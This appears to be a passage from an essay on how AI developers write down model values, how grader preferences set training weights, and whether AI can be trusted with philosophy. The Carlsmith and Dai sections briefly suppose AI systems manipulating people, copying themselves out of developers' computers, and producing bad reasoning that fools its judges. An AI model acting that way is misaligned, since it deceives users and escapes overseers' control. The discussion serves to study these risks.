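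### Principles in ordinary language

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken the more practical approach of describing in ordinary English how they want their models to behave and training them to follow the description. They rely on the models' judgement where the wording doesn't settle a case. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because they will meet situations that their instructions don't address.

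This approach postpones exact definitions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense. Unlike Carnap, Anthropic keeps the vague concepts and hopes that a model trained on a great deal of human writing will apply them as a thoughtful person would.

OpenAI organised the October 2026 version of its Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

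The companies differ most over benefit. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the October revision, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that models shouldn't pursue it independently. If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term well-being as well as their requests. It wants Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good influence in someone's life, but warns against paternalism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks the contrast may have widened in October, when OpenAI removed its guidance about loving humanity and being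 curious.

Both companies leave most decisions about a person's life to that person. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants its model to consider how someone might respond to relevant facts or more time to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can help them reflect on whether they will regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made, so it can't act on extrapolated wishes without asking. This guidance fits a user who has never thought about the matter better than it fits Alice, who had already decided that the assistant should refuse. The passage supports reminding her of that decision, but doesn't settle which of her two decisions the assistant should follow.

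OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not letting anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines did not change in 2026. Anthropic gives Claude something closer to a test. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should suspect that something is wrong if it would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing them. This would rule out the subliminal campaign for adoption in Pettigrew's example. It might not rule out one-sided arguments from a model that is comfortable admitting they are one-sided, and it works only if the model's sense of what it could comfortably disclose is reliable.

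### Who sets the weights?

A written principle affects a model only through training or through the text the model reads while answering. Suppose a company asks graders, who may be people or other models, which of two replies to Alice better fits its principles. One reply reminds her of her first request before placing the order, and the other just places it. If the graders prefer the reminder 70 per cent of the time, the usual training method gives it a higher score, and the gap between the two scores is

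ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Another company might use the same principles with graders who prefer the reminder only 40 per cent of the time. Its gap would be ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) ≈ −0.41, and its assistant would learn to order without comment. The two companies would have the same published values but opposite objectives, and neither would have written down how much weight to give agency relative to convenience.

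So when developers train a model this way, using ordinary language doesn't avoid formalisation. There is still a formal objective, but outsiders can't easily see it, and the graders determine the weights. Writing the principles down still has advantages. Users can point to a published text when they think a model has behaved badly, and critics can argue about the text before the company trains the next model. OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people rather than for the model, partly so that they can tell whether a behaviour is intended. It has also released test scenarios for checking how well its models follow the text.

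The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully do so. Training may lag behind revisions or accidentally teach something else, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI doesn't expect greater intelligence to make guidance unnecessary, since intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If that is right, the judgement these companies rely on has to come from human writing, training and the examples they choose. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers because several principles support the same reply. Such examples show little about how the principles are weighted, which matters only when they conflict.

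### Leaving the philosophy to AI systems

Carlsmith thinks that for most philosophical questions, it is reasonable to build AI systems first and ask for their help afterwards, if they become better philosophers than people. He agrees that a good future probably depends on getting consciousness, moral status and metaethics (the study of what morality is) right at some point. But he thinks we don't have to solve these problems now, or even know what procedure would solve them. He thinks developers should aim for AI systems that follow instructions, don't escape human control, and help our institutions deal with later problems.

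He gives several reasons to think this doesn't require much philosophy. Nobody needs a sophisticated theory to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone or copy itself out of its developer's computers. An AI system's concept of honesty also doesn't have to match ours exactly, as long as the two agree in the situations it meets. They are more likely to agree if the system treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour than if it tries to be as honest as possible, because maximising tends to lead to strange cases. Mistakes about borderline cases also often matter less. If we value life and can't decide whether a self-copying computer pattern is alive, the features that make us doubt it may also give us less reason to care about it. When a well-behaved system is unsure, it can often ask us.

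According to Carlsmith, the question of what counts as manipulation can't wait until better AI systems can help us answer it, as policies for settling space can. We will be talking to those systems while they help us, and most of the advanced ones will be able to manipulate us if they choose to. They will also encounter ways of influencing people that we have never considered and may not be able to understand. A system would therefore have to extend our idea of manipulation to new cases as we would want before we could use it to work out how the idea should be extended.

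A system can't reliably find out whether its influence is acceptable by asking us, because it has to choose how to word the question. If Alice's assistant asks, "Do you still want me to protect your health?", she may answer differently than if it asks, "Do you want me to stop nagging you?" Carlsmith's argument shows that developers need to recognise the most dangerous forms of manipulation, and train systems to avoid them, before relying on those systems for advice about the rest. It doesn't show that we need a complete definition of manipulation.

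Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to be able to do philosophy the way people would want, but worries more about whether they will. A system might know how we would extend our concept of manipulation and still apply a different one. Training it to use ours may be especially hard because researchers can test a forecasting method on past events but have no comparable way to check whether a moral conclusion is true.

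### Can we recognise good philosophy?

Wei Dai, whose list of problems for philosophers left out changing preferences, is more worried about relying on AI for philosophy. Dai points out that we don't know what good philosophical reasoning consists of. People readily accept bad philosophical ideas, yet somehow seem to make progress over long periods. AI systems might be bad at philosophy when we need it, in which case everything would have to wait for human philosophers. Or they might persuade us of conclusions we would never have reached on our own, and we might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

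In an online exchange with Dai, a researcher defending OpenAI's plans for automating alignment research partly agreed. The researcher was less optimistic about automating philosophy than technical work, because they could easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that was wrong but very hard to refute. However, they doubted that preventing the worst risks would require many new philosophical solutions, and thought that questions about which beings have moral status could wait for some time. Dai answered that even a few unsolved problems could be a serious obstacle. Postponing questions about moral status also seems acceptable mainly to people who care most about the distant future. If AI systems can already suffer, or if their decisions cause animals to suffer, that harm will occur before the questions are answered.

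Dai suggested training systems simultaneously in all the kinds of reasoning that alignment research needs, so that developers would notice early if philosophy was lagging behind. This would help less if the system's philosophy was bad but looked good, since it could fool the people judging it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, whether AI models could tell which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers would agree with the recorded preferences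 77 per cent of the time.

The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with an average of 46 for random guessing. Random guessing would do at least as well roughly 4 per cent of the time, so even this result is only weak evidence of skill. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If these 74 are part of the same set, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

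Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance on the same test, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But if general ability carried over fully to this task, these two models should have done clearly better than guessing.

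The human benchmark has weaknesses too. The labels record which proposals researchers liked, not which projects would have succeeded. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that the models used little computation and couldn't search the web. The reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. Still, before the discussions, researchers agreed only about 53 per cent of the time. If experts need to talk before they agree about experiments, they may find it even harder to agree about which AI-written philosophy is good.

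Models do much better when they can find out whether they were right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments on fixed research problems, another AI system ran the experiments, and the models drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). The two tests used different models and measured different things, but an experiment can reveal a bad idea within hours, whereas a model judging a proposal on paper gets no such correction. Such correction is usually missing in philosophy too, and nearly always in ethics.

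### Questions that acting already answers

We can safely postpone a question if a system can act without relying on any particular answer, or if people can notice and undo its mistakes. An assistant that books trains doesn't need a theory of well-being, and we can test whether Alice's assistant remembers her instructions without agreeing on a definition of general intelligence.

An AI system's actions settle other questions even if nobody has thought about them. When Alice asks for her burger, the assistant either orders it or doesn't, so its designers need some rule for conflicts between her earlier and later requests. They can choose a rule that keeps mistakes small, such as letting her cancel the restriction after a two-day delay, without first resolving what personal identity is. Similarly, a system that controls an aquifer gives the fish some weight, even if that weight is zero. If nobody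 knows how much the fish matter, its designers can at least make it favor plans that don't permanently drain the lake.

Limits on influence must be set even earlier, because people need their own judgement to notice and correct the other mistakes. Alice can complain if an assistant wrongly refuses her a burger, and its makers can then change the rule, but she may see no reason to complain if it has persuaded her by unfair means that she never wanted one.
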